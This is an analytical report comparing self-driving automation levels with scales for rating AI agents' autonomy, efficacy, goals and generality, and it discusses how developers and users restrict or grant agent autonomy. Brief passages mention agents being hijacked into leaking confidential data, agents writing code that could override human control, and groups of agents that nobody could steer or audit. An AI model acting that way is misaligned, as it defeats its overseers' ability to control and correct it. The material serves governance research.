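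An unattended train receives a "mission", which IEC defines as an instruction for a journey from one place to another, including the stops and times. It follows a fixed route under fixed rules. It can make one journey after another all day without anyone directing it, so it rates high for time. If something blocks the track, it stops and waits until the track is clear or staff intervene. A thermostat and the automatic missile launcher have the same ratings.

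The car and the train are both at the top of their automation scales, but their agency differs. The car can choose among more steps and has more ways around an obstacle, while the train runs for longer without instructions. Under Dung's rule for comparing dimensions of agency, neither has more agency overall.

Two level 5 cars can also differ. In a taxi fleet, software may assign one trip after another, and SAE International says it may even select the destinations, based on purposes the fleet's operator has defined. A car with such software on board would rate high on time and medium on goals. It would still be level 5, because choosing where to go is not part of the driving task.

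### What an agency scale must add

Both transport scales list the functions of a job that a human operator used to do and record which ones the machine has taken over. Railway News' *The Ghost in the Machine* (2025) describes the railway grades as defining "who does what". The operator's employer or passenger has already chosen the goal. At the top level, the job no longer needs an operator.

Such a scale ends when the machine performs all of a job's functions, whatever they are. The actual levels are coarser than a count of functions, but they have the same limit because the operator's share cannot fall below zero. Even the "unlimited" conditions at SAE level 5 include only roads and weather that a human driver could manage.

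| | Automation level | Agency scale |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | A user or timetable supplies them | Must record whether the system forms or changes its own |
| Task | A fixed list of functions | Must allow open-ended tasks with steps that nobody listed |
| Obstruction | The system hands over or stops safely | Must record whether it looks for other means |
| Top of the scale | The task needs no operator | No natural top |

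The choice of goals matters most for comparisons with AI. A perfect driver who goes wherever a passenger asks and a car that decides for itself where to go could perform the driving task identically, so no refinement of the automation levels could distinguish them.

Nobody can write a complete list of the functions involved in an open-ended task such as "increase this company's sales". A system might write advertisements, change prices or find a new supplier, and each choice creates further tasks. Its agency depends partly on its ability to find steps that its user didn't think of, so a scale that assigned functions in advance would fail to measure part of that agency.

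Persistence can conflict with good automation. A car qualifies as level 4 partly because it can abandon a trip safely when something breaks. A car that kept trying to reach the office with a failed sensor would be more persistent, but it would be a worse car. A high automation level can therefore be reassuring in a way that a high agency rating is not.

Finally, an agency scale has no obvious last step, because another system might always form more goals or find more ways around an obstacle. The "high" rating on each agency question covers every system past a threshold, with no upper limit.

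*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the car levels into a six-step scale of autonomy for AI agents. It adds separate scales for efficacy, goal complexity and generality, which the car levels leave out, and uses them to rate a Waymo car. The highest grade of goal complexity is for systems that can generate their own goals "in an unbounded way".

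The adaptation also changes the meaning of the top level. A level 5 car still goes where its user sends it, whereas an AI agent at the highest autonomy level performs all tasks "without oversight or control". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not consider this a desirable aim unless the system's effects are contained, its capabilities are limited and it is robustly aligned, meaning that it reliably acts as people intend. The definition of level 5 for cars needs no such warning, although a particular level 5 car might be unsafe.

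### Criticisms from human-factors research

Human-factors researchers study how people work with machines, and many of them dislike automation levels. They have long worried about what happens to the person whose job a machine has partly taken over. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers tend to leave operators with the tasks that could not be automated and the job of monitoring the machine. People are bad at watching for rare events over long periods. They also lose skills they don't practice, and then have to use them when conditions are at their worst.

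Levels 2 and 3 both depend on a human driver. At level 2 the driver must keep watching a system that usually performs well, while at level 3 the driver can stop watching but must take over on request. Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan criticised the definition of level 3 in 2019 because it assumes that the driver will respond appropriately and in time, which drivers may not do.

In a 2017 simulator experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers under no time pressure took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control. A car at 110 km/h covers nearly 800 metres in 26 seconds. Drivers might react faster in an emergency, but they wouldn't necessarily react well.

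Waymo's chief executive said in 2017 that the company had given up on features that require a driver to take over, after people testing an earlier system on real roads napped and put on make-up. This is a reason to doubt that manufacturers should move through the levels in order, because a level 3 system automates more than a level 2 system but may give the driver a harder job.

Another criticism is that a single number leaves out too much. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed in 2000 that designers consider automation separately for four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A medical alarm gathers and analyses a great deal of information but takes no action, while a remote-controlled robot acts but makes few decisions. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, recommended dropping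 levels of autonomy because it thought they drew too much attention to the computer and too little to how the computer and its operator work together.

Assigning levels by design intent can also obscure what a person must do at a given moment. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber was developing the system to drive without human help, and under SAE's rule the need for a test driver did not lower its level. But the driver's duty that night was to supervise the car, much as at level 2.

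### The case for keeping the levels

The best argument for the levels is that they assign responsibility clearly. SAE International lists clarifying the driver's role as their first purpose, followed by helping lawmakers decide which systems a rule should cover. At level 2 the driver must watch the road, at level 3 the driver must only stay awake, and at level 4 the driver needs to do neither. The standard excludes fractional levels because they would blur these roles. For example, a "level 3.5" system that handled most failures by itself would leave it unclear whether the driver could sleep.

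The criticisms about attention do not refute this argument. Drivers may be bad at the role that level 3 assigns them, but naming the role lets researchers test how well people perform it, and they could conclude that no car should require it. A level under the standard also does not certify that a feature is safe. The levels are technical classifications, not legal ones, so legislators still have to decide who is financially or criminally liable for a crash.

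Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes that decision without using SAE's numbers. While an authorised self-driving feature is engaged, the person in the driving seat is generally not liable for how the car drives, but must take over when the car issues a valid demand. A company is responsible for how the feature drives. The law keeps the division of duties, which is the most useful part of the levels, and adds consequences for failing to perform those duties.

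A similar division is harder to make for AI agents because their tasks have no fixed list of functions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* instead grades agents by the role the user keeps.

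## Four AI systems rated on autonomy, efficacy, goals and generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade an AI agent on four scales, each running from 0 to 5. The first, which they adapted from the levels used for self-driving cars, measures autonomy. The others measure efficacy (how much a single system can directly change its environment), the complexity of the goals it can pursue, and the generality of its abilities. Together, the four grades form the system's "agentic profile".

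Kasirzadeh and Gabriel drew the scales from a comparison of seven definitions of AI agents that computer scientists published between 1995 and 2024. They find autonomy, efficacy and goals in all seven. Generality is not explicit in every definition, but they include it because it has long interested AI researchers. None of the scales requires humanlike mental states. For example, a robot may find its way around a room without humanlike beliefs about it.

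Efficacy is the most important of the four properties for comparing agency with impact, because agency and impact overlap by definition if a system's power to change things is part of its agency.

### The scales for autonomy, goals and generality

The "principal" in this table is whoever the agent acts for, usually a person or a group of people.

| Grade | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
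|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as its principal dictates | Pursues no goal | Performs no task in any domain |
| 1 | Automates one task, while the principal directly oversees the rest | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Automates a range of tasks, while the principal stays ready to take control | Pursues one goal through a more complex sequence of actions | Masters closely related tasks, such as board games |
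| 3 | Does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions | Splits a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works in several domains that need different cognitive abilities |
| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances | Balances and sequences many subgoals, which may themselves be hard | Works in most domains of human cognitive work |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight or control | Also generates its own goals without limit and interprets vague ones | Does every human cognitive task |

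Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare a complex goal to a maze. The goal is more complex if the route is longer, if each junction offers more choices, or if the agent must do several things at once. Turning off a light is simple, while choosing the right interest rate for a national economy is complex. Constraints add complexity too, since "achieve X without letting Y happen" is harder than "achieve X".

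They suggest several ways to measure this. One is the length of the plan a task requires, compared with the effort a human would need. This resembles the time horizons researchers now use to compare AI models. Another is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest possible description of the goal. These two measures can give different results. For example, a few lines are enough to define a win at Go, but winning takes a hundred or more well-chosen moves.

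Grades 1 to 4 of goal complexity do not depend on who chose the goal, so a system could reach GC.4 while pursuing only goals that its user supplied. Who chose the goal matters only at grade 5, which also requires the quite different skill of interpreting vague instructions.

Generality is the most doubtful of the four as a dimension of agency. Teaching AlphaGo chess as well would have made it more general, but it would not have made it pursue victory at Go any more persistently. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) leaves generality out of its five dimensions: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence, which is consistency of memory, context and intent over time. Shavit and colleagues also separate agenticness from generality, but less consistently, because they count goal complexity as a component of agenticness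 and define it partly by how wide a range of goals a system can achieve.

A general system has more means to choose from, so it can get around obstacles that would stop a specialist. This is a reason to expect general systems to have more agency, but it doesn't make generality a kind of agency.

The generality of a single system also differs from the generality of a technology. Each electric motor in a 1920s factory might drive only one machine, but electricity had uses in almost every industry. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that generality alone would not make a system a general-purpose technology.

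### The efficacy matrix

Efficacy depends on how much control a system has within its environment and on how consequential that environment is. An AI adviser that can only recommend trades has less efficacy than one that can execute trades worth millions of dollars.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish four degrees of control over an environment. At the lowest, a system can only observe. Constrained control has effects that are usually local and temporary, while intermediate control produces substantial and lasting change. Comprehensive control approaches full command.

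They also distinguish three kinds of environment. A simulated environment has fixed boundaries, and its operators can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the system affects the outside world only through people who interpret its output or act on it. In a physical environment, the system acts on objects directly, and some results may be irreversible.

| Environment | Only observes | Constrained control | Intermediate control | Comprehensive control |
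|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

For systems that do more than observe, the efficacy grade in the matrix is *c* + *e* − 1, where *c* numbers the three remaining degrees of control from 1 to 3 and *e* numbers the three environments from 1 to 3. One step in control therefore raises the grade as much as one step in environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not argue for this equivalence. They describe the values as heuristics and expect that some uses will need different weights.

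A more exact measure of control might be "empowerment", which Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005. It is the largest amount of information that a system's actions can carry about what its sensors will register afterwards:

empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*′),

where *A* is the action, *S*′ is the later sensor state, *I* is the information they share, and the maximum is over all the ways the system could distribute its choices among its actions. A robot that can reliably bring about any one of eight distinguishable states has an empowerment of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If its actions make no difference, it has none. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put the measure on a scale from 0 to 1 and divide that into thirds for the three higher degrees of control.

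Empowerment does not reflect how much the outcomes matter. A program that can set every pixel on a screen has far more empowerment than one that can only open or close the floodgates of a dam. The second part of efficacy, the kind of environment, is supposed to correct for this.

The three environments omit a common case. A program that transfers money through a bank's software changes the outside world with no person in between, so its environment is not mediated, but it does not handle physical objects either. Many current agents act mainly through websites and other software, so their efficacy grades depend on how the rater classifies this case.

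### How the four systems score

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel apply the scales to four systems in their April 2025 preprint.

| Scale | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | Waymo car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3 | A.2 | A.3 | A.4 |
| Efficacy | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Goal complexity | GC.2 | GC.3 | GC.4 | GC.4 |
| Generality | G.1 | G.3 | G.3 | G.2 |

AlphaGo chooses its moves without supervision, but people start and end its games and deal with technical problems. Its single goal is to maximise its chance of winning, which takes a complex sequence of moves, and it can do nothing except play Go. It gets only E.1 for efficacy because it acts in a simulated game and cannot change the rules. That grade is debatable because AlphaGo has more control over the result than any human opponent, and comprehensive control of a simulation would be E.3.

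ChatGPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, writes its replies independently, but a person has to start each task and check the answer. It can influence the world only through its readers, so its environment is mediated. It responds sensibly to many complicated requests but lacks the step-by-step reasoning to break down the hardest ones. It rates fairly high on generality because it can translate, give advice, find information and write code.

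Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also a language model, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate it as equipped with tools such as browser control. It can carry out long sequences of actions without direct supervision and coordinate several objectives. It still works mainly through people, but its ability to operate software directly raises its efficacy rating to E.3.

The Waymo car drives through complicated streets without human control, although it may ask remote staff for help in unusual cases. Its efficacy is rated E.4 because it moves a heavy object among people, with effects that nobody can undo. To achieve its main goal of a safe trip, it plans a route, avoids obstacles, obeys traffic rules and balances safety against speed and comfort. Its abilities are limited to driving and navigation.

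### Rating a more recent agent

All four systems are old by the standards of 2026. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 newer agents that were publicly available at the end of 2025. Its descriptions are based on public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers, not on tests of the agents' behaviour.

One of the four rated systems is OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites for its user. It works on a virtual computer that has a browser and a command-line terminal with limited network access. The user must approve sensitive steps, such as completing an online purchase.

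This report's own rating of ChatGPT Agent, as it stood at the start of 2026, is A.3, E.3, GC.4 and G.3:

- The approval rule fits A.3, because the agent does most of the work but needs input on critical decisions.
- E.3 follows the treatment of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has similar access to websites. Someone who thinks direct action through software should count as much as physical action would choose E.4.
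- GC.4 also rests on the comparison with Claude. Staufer and colleagues require every agent in the index to break complex goals into subgoals, but in practice they accept three tool calls in a row and a task set without step-by-step instructions, which would be weak evidence for GC.4 by itself.
- G.3 is a cautious grade. G.4 would require evidence of success in most areas of human cognitive work.

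Claude 3.5 Sonnet received the same profile. Each grade covers a wide range, so the match does not show that agents had stopped improving. A system that can complete ten-minute jobs and one that can complete day-long projects might both be at GC.4.

Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, would rate A.4 for autonomy. Staufer and colleagues report that it runs without approval steps once a user starts it, and that users cannot easily intervene until it finishes. Comet and ChatGPT Agent do similar work on the web, so the difference in autonomy comes largely from what their developers let them do unsupervised.

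### Why the grades should not be added

Adding the four grades into a single score for agency would rank the Waymo car first only because of its efficacy. The totals would be 7 for AlphaGo (3 + 1 + 2 + 1), 10 for ChatGPT-3.5, 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 14 for the car. Without efficacy, they would be 6, 8, 10 and 10. Claude and the car would tie because the car is one grade higher in autonomy and Claude is one grade higher in generality.

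Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rightly do not add the grades. The numbers are ordinal, so they give the order of the grades but not the distances between them. Nobody has shown that the step from G.2 to G.3 is as large as the step from E.3 to E.4. If the six generality grades were numbered 0, 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7, their order would be the same, but Claude's total would rise to 15 while the Waymo car's would stay at 14.

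Dung's rule for comparing agents on several dimensions requires only the order of their ratings on each dimension. Claude ranks above both ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo because it equals or exceeds them on every dimension and exceeds each on at least one. The Waymo car ranks above AlphaGo for the same reason. The rule doesn't rank the other three pairs, including Claude and the Waymo car. Removing efficacy doesn't settle whether Claude or the car has more agency, since the car still rates higher on autonomy and Claude on generality.

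### The case for counting causal power as agency

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that something unable to influence its environment is not an agent, and all seven definitions they compare involve acting on an environment in some way. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) cites the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders for the related view that an artificial system can be an agent through its causal efficacy even if it has no mental states like ours.

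Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, give a more specific reason. They list four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- Underspecification: the system can achieve a goal without being told how.
- Directness of impact: its actions affect the world with no human in between.
- Goal-directedness: it acts as if its designers had built or trained it for a particular measurable objective.
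- Long-term planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future.

One example is a literature review. A person using a search engine has to type the queries, choose and read the papers, and write up the findings. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the searching and selecting itself. The person has delegated the work, as an employer does to an employee, and delegation saves little effort if the employer still has to carry out every step.

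An impact can be direct but small, such as a thermostat's effect on a boiler, or indirect but large, such as a war that results from a chatbot's advice to a president. Chan and colleagues say that directness of impact is the characteristic closest to autonomy. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, interpret Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy in much the same way, as direct interaction with the environment through tools and without people in the loop.

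*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a system with wider scope to act has more choices to make, and more complex ones. If agency consists partly in choosing one's own actions, such a system could have more agency.

*Extended Creativity* (2025) defines creative agency partly by whether others see actions as significant. It argues that even a highly autonomous system may lack agency if its actions have no meaningful impact within a creative field. Applied to agency in general, the same definition would imply that a novelist who hides her manuscripts becomes an agent when somebody finds them.

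### The case against

Someone can change a system's efficacy without changing the system. Connecting a language model to a company's bank account raises its efficacy, and disconnecting it lowers its efficacy again, although the model works in exactly the same way throughout. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the profile of an agent built on a given model may vary hugely with its environment and tools. Similarly, a prisoner in a locked cell has lost most of her power to affect the world, but she can still form goals and plan as well as before, and may spend all day working on an escape.

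*Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* separates what an agent's design makes possible from what the agent is allowed to do and what it actually does. For example, an employee with full administrator access to a computer system may use that access only for a few routine tasks. Efficacy partly measures this access, which depends more on the employee's position than on her character.

Many definitions of agency omit the size of a system's effects. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, interpret agency as goal-directedness, or acting as if trying to steer the world in some direction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) counts a chess program as having agency because it keeps moving towards checkmate whatever its opponent does. It considers goal-directed behaviour dangerous in combination with other capabilities, but not in itself. *From the logic of coordination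 to goal-directed reasoning* lists intentionality, autonomy, adaptivity and sociality as the lasting properties of artificial agents, and does not list causal power separately.

Shavit and colleagues disagree most directly with the efficacy matrix. Their four components of agenticness are the complexity of a system's goals, the complexity of its environment, its adaptability, and how independently it can achieve its goals. They say agenticness does not depend on having a physical form, and they consider many digital systems more agentic than most robots. They think physical consequences can increase the risks and opportunities of a system without making it more agentic. The matrix, by contrast, adds two grades for moving from a simulated environment to a physical one, at any level of control above observation.

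Even researchers who include interaction with the environment often measure something other than the size of its effects. Lassiter and Bent define environmental interaction partly by a system's impact, but the tests they collect for it mostly measure skill. For navigation, one standard score over *N* trials is

(1/*N*) Σ *Sᵢ* × *ℓᵢ* / max(*pᵢ*, *ℓᵢ*),

where *Sᵢ* is 1 if the agent reaches its destination in trial *i* and 0 if it fails, *ℓᵢ* is the length of the shortest route, and *pᵢ* is the length of the route it took. An agent that walks 20 metres to a place 10 metres away scores 0.5 for that trial. The score would be the same whether it went there to fetch a cup or to shut down a power station. This is a measure of capability.

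For a comparison of agency with impact, the main objection to counting efficacy as part of agency is circularity. Shavit and colleagues expect AI to have larger effects as it becomes more agentic, an important claim that could be false. But if agency includes efficacy, a rise in agency may already include a rise in the power to cause effects, which would make the claim partly true by definition. To test it, researchers would have to hold efficacy constant while varying the rest of agency. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) holds efficacy constant, but it studies how people assign causal responsibility to AI. It adopts Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition of agency and varies only autonomy, keeping goal complexity and generality fixed as well.

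The arguments on the two sides are partly compatible. Agency requires some means of acting, and autonomy includes acting without a human intermediary, but neither point implies that a system gains agency whenever its actions become more consequential. The strongest objection is the choice argument, because new tools can give a system more options as well as more power. But the relevant change is then in the choices the system makes, which the question of who chooses the steps already covers.

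Kasirzadeh and Gabriel still have a good reason to include efficacy. They designed the profiles to help regulators, who need to know what harm a system could do as well as how independently it acts. Each profile also lists efficacy separately, so a reader who wants a narrower measure of agency can ignore it.

### Efficacy and total impact

Efficacy describes one system, while impact covers all the uses of a technology. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* observes that chatbots may affect society significantly, but largely through the people who use them. Each conversation may have little direct effect, but the total could be enormous.

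Suppose a chatbot saves 100 million people one minute of work each per day, or about 1.7 million hours in total. A driverless taxi that runs 20 hours a day replaces 20 hours of a driver's work, so it would take more than 80,000 taxis to save as much time. The taxi still has higher efficacy than the chatbot. The figures are invented, and working time is only one kind of impact.

Conversely, a system can have a high efficacy grade but little impact. One that controlled the heating, water, light and robotic arms of a single greenhouse would have comprehensive control of a physical environment, which is grade E.5 in the matrix. Hardly anyone outside the greenhouse would notice. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel intend the environment's importance to human life to affect the grade, but the matrix classifies environments only as simulated, mediated or physical.

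The preprint is not entirely consistent about scale. When presenting the matrix, it mentions scale of impact as something a later version might add. It later says that building agents into services with hundreds of millions of users causes "dramatic spikes in efficacy". Wide use increases impact, but it would raise the efficacy of a single system only if that system coordinated its actions across all those users.

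Staufer and colleagues separate agency from impact more clearly. Their index includes an agent only if it meets four criteria for agency (autonomy, goal complexity, environmental interaction and generality) and at least one for impact. The impact criteria are public interest, such as 10,000 internet searches; a developer worth at least $1 billion; or a developer that belongs to certain industry groups or has signed certain safety commitments. These criteria suggest that an agent might matter but don't measure its effects, so a new product from a company worth $1 billion would meet the impact requirement before it had any effect.

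### Applying the agency questions

| | Who sets the goal? | Who chooses the steps? | How long without direction? | Does it persist when obstructed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Waymo car | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| ChatGPT Agent | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |

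AlphaGo and the Waymo car get the same ratings as the level 5 car. AlphaGo pursues a goal that someone else chose, selects from a familiar set of moves, works for the length of a game, and changes its plan when its opponent gets in the way. AlphaGo and the Waymo car have very different efficacy grades, but this does not affect these ratings.

ChatGPT-3.5 chooses the words of its reply but stops after each reply. The two tool-using agents set subgoals within the user's broad aim. They can also use a browser and other software to take steps the user did not foresee, though they normally stop when the task is over.

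On these questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has more agency than the Waymo car by Dung's rule, because it rates higher on goals and steps and the same on the other two. The car ranked higher on the simple total of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grades. It is more physically dangerous to people in its path, though it has less choice over what it does.

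## One AI research assistant at five levels of autonomy

The contrast between Comet and ChatGPT Agent suggests that much of an agent's autonomy depends on what its developer allows. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington build on this idea with a scale that grades an agent by the role its user keeps: operator at level 1, collaborator at level 2, consultant at level 3, approver at level 4 and observer at level 5.

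The running example is a research assistant on its user's computer. It can operate programs through the screen, browse the web, run code and write documents. The user wants a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The model, the tools and the request are the same at all five levels of autonomy.

### From operator to observer

At level 1, the user plans the work and the assistant helps on demand. When she opens a search engine, it suggests queries. She picks a report to read and can ask for a summary. When she downloads data and opens a code editor, the assistant suggests completions for her code. It may be able to plan the whole project, but its developer has left planning to her. This arrangement suits high-stakes expert work and people who want to learn the skill themselves.

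At level 2 the assistant drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. She assigns it the reading and handles the hypotheses and data analysis herself. When a paywall blocks an article, the assistant reports the problem and she tells it to move on. She can take over any of its tasks, for instance if it starts citing papers that don't exist.

At level 3 the assistant does the research and asks its user for advice. If she wants to see the research questions before it looks for any data, it revises its plan. It asks which parts of the literature to explore further and checks its references with her. She can pause it and request changes, but she can't edit its work directly or take over.

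At level 4, the assistant displays its plan without inviting comments. The user has listed in advance the actions that need her approval, such as logging in to a website. The assistant chooses its own data sets. If an analysis tool requires an access key, it asks her for one, and if she has none, it changes the analysis to avoid the tool. Before writing the report, it asks her to confirm a bullet-pointed format, whereas a level 3 assistant might have asked what she wanted from the report.

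At level 5 the assistant finds the data, writes the code, draws the charts and polishes the report, working around any obstacles by itself. The user can read a log of its activity, but her only control is an emergency off switch. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They think such an agent may be justified when it works in a closed environment, or when the material is so complex that human help would make the result worse.

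| Level | Who sets the goal? | Who chooses the steps? | How long without direction? | Does it persist when obstructed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: user as operator | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
| 2: collaborator | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| 3: consultant | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| 4: approver | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| 5: observer | Medium | High | Medium | High |

By Dung's rule, the assistant has more agency at each higher level, although the model is the same. As the user does less, the assistant has more steps to choose and more obstacles to deal with alone. Even at level 5, it rates medium on goals and time, because the user supplies the question and the assistant stops when the report is finished.

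Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, whether a person or another AI agent. A level 1 agent could therefore take all its instructions from a level 5 agent, with no person directing either.

### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unsupervised if its task is simple enough. But capability limits how much autonomy is useful for a given task. An agent that cannot analyse data won't produce a good economic report just because its user stops intervening.

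They also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. A program that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it processes figures in the background all day. An agent with many tools that often stops to ask for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Because this kind of agency depends on the available tools, it is close to what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call efficacy.

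One proposed use of the levels is an autonomy certificate, a digital document that sets the highest level at which an agent may operate. It would cover a particular model, set of tools and environment. A government agency, nonprofit or company could issue it. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent stays at or below the claimed level, and the issuer would run its own tests. Adding a tool would require a renewal, because new abilities, such as altering a database, give the agent new occasions to ask for approval.

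Certificates could help developers combine agents. A group of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a group of only level 5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could easily steer or audit it. Certificates could also guide safety testing. Some companies' safety frameworks treat the ability to earn money autonomously as a warning sign, but Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs one simple approval to do so is about as risky as one that needs none. This is also a reason not to read the level numbers as grades of risk.

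To find an agent's level, they suggest an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and counts as level 5 if its score reaches a threshold *T*. Otherwise, a standby user gives approvals, then advice, then more direct help until it passes. If *T* is 80%, an agent that scores 60% alone, 75% with approvals and 85% with advice is at level 3.

This procedure partly measures capability, so a better model with the same rules for consulting its user might score 85% alone and count as level 5. The test also suits the certificates poorly, because a certificate is a guarantee that the agent will not exceed its level. An agent that skipped a required approval would still get a lower level if it then failed the task.

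### Control of the program

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades agents by how much of a program's flow the model controls, meaning which instructions run and in what order. All four researchers work at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

| Level | What the model controls | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing in the flow, since the program only displays its output | Everything |
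| Router | Which prepared branch of the program runs | How each branch works |
| Tool call | How a function runs, including its inputs | What the functions do |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, when, how and for how long | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | The code itself, which it writes and runs | Nothing |

A program that sorts a company's email could be a router. The model labels each message as a complaint or a question, and code a programmer has already written sends the message to the right department.

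Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people grow as users give up control. For example, a simple processor can print a false statement, which a reader may catch, whereas a multi-step agent can act on it and make further errors. Outsiders can also hijack an agent and have it send them confidential information, which they then use against other people. An agent that can write and run any code could override human control altogether. A more autonomous agent helps its user more but is also more likely to replace an employee. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that developers should build only semi-autonomous systems.

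They reached this view by reviewing research and product descriptions, so it is a reasoned expectation about risk, not a measured rate of harm. Their definition of full autonomy varies. The top level of their scale covers any model that creates and runs new code, but their argument is about systems that do so "beyond predefined constraints". A level 4 research assistant writes code to analyse its data, so it would be fully autonomous by the first definition, but not by the second if it ran in a restricted part of the computer. The second definition makes the proposed ban easier to defend, because the first would also cover the many supervised programming tools that now write and run code.

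### Capability and permission

A company can judge an employee fully able to do a job and still require her to get approval first. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) apply this practice to AI agents at ExxonMobil, their employer. The paper uses one scale for what a system can do and another for what the company permits it to do.

| Level | Capability (C) | Permission (A) |
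|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises patterns and returns results when called | Performs one bounded task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to advise | Recommends, while people carry out every action |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools for a defined task | Acts under supervision, with approvals, reversible steps or other safeguards |
| 4 | Completes open-ended work from a goal | Pursues a goal that people set, without approval of each step |
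| 5 | Runs a whole operation over a long period | Makes decisions under standing policies |

Reviewers first assess the system's capability level, and its permission level can't be higher than that. They then lower the permission level until the risk is acceptable, based on how bad a mistake would be and whether anyone could undo it. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company should redesign the system before using it.

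One of the two example systems finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It can detect a gap, diagnose the cause and start a repair, which puts its capability at C4. The company limits its permission to A3 because a careless repair could corrupt other data. The second system helps oilfield engineers, who review about 20,000 reports a year. It has capability C3 but permission A2, so it only makes recommendations. Nobody can check its conclusions against independent data, and a wrongly sized piece of equipment is hard to correct once it is in a well.

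Zheng and colleagues claim these deployments show that the framework manages risk effectively, but they report no accident rates and no comparison with another method. The examples do show that a company can restrict a system to less than it is capable of doing, as the design-decision claim requires.

"Build a market analysis report" is listed as a typical C4 task, so the research assistant would be at about C4 whatever its user's role. Its permission would rise from A1 when the user is an operator to A4 when the user is an observer. It would not reach A5, because it would still be working on a question that someone had given it.

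Zheng and colleagues complain that the five user roles come with no method for weighing the consequences of a given level. The criticism is fair, because Level 5 could describe an agent that sorts holiday photographs or one that trades shares.

### How much autonomy people grant

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with agents running on its Claude models. Some came from Claude Code, the company's own programming agent, and the rest from agents its customers built.

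By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve every action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision from checking each action to watching and stepping in. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which would need more correction.

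The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. It rose smoothly even when Anthropic released new models. Capability alone would have produced jumps at those releases, so the smooth rise supports the view that autonomy can change separately from capability.

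Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Its better evidence comes from its own staff, whose success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. It also compares the length of turns with an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. The two are not directly comparable, as the company acknowledges, because METR's figure measures human working time and a turn measures the model's running time. A model that finished a five-hour job in 20 minutes would produce a short turn even if nobody had limited its autonomy.

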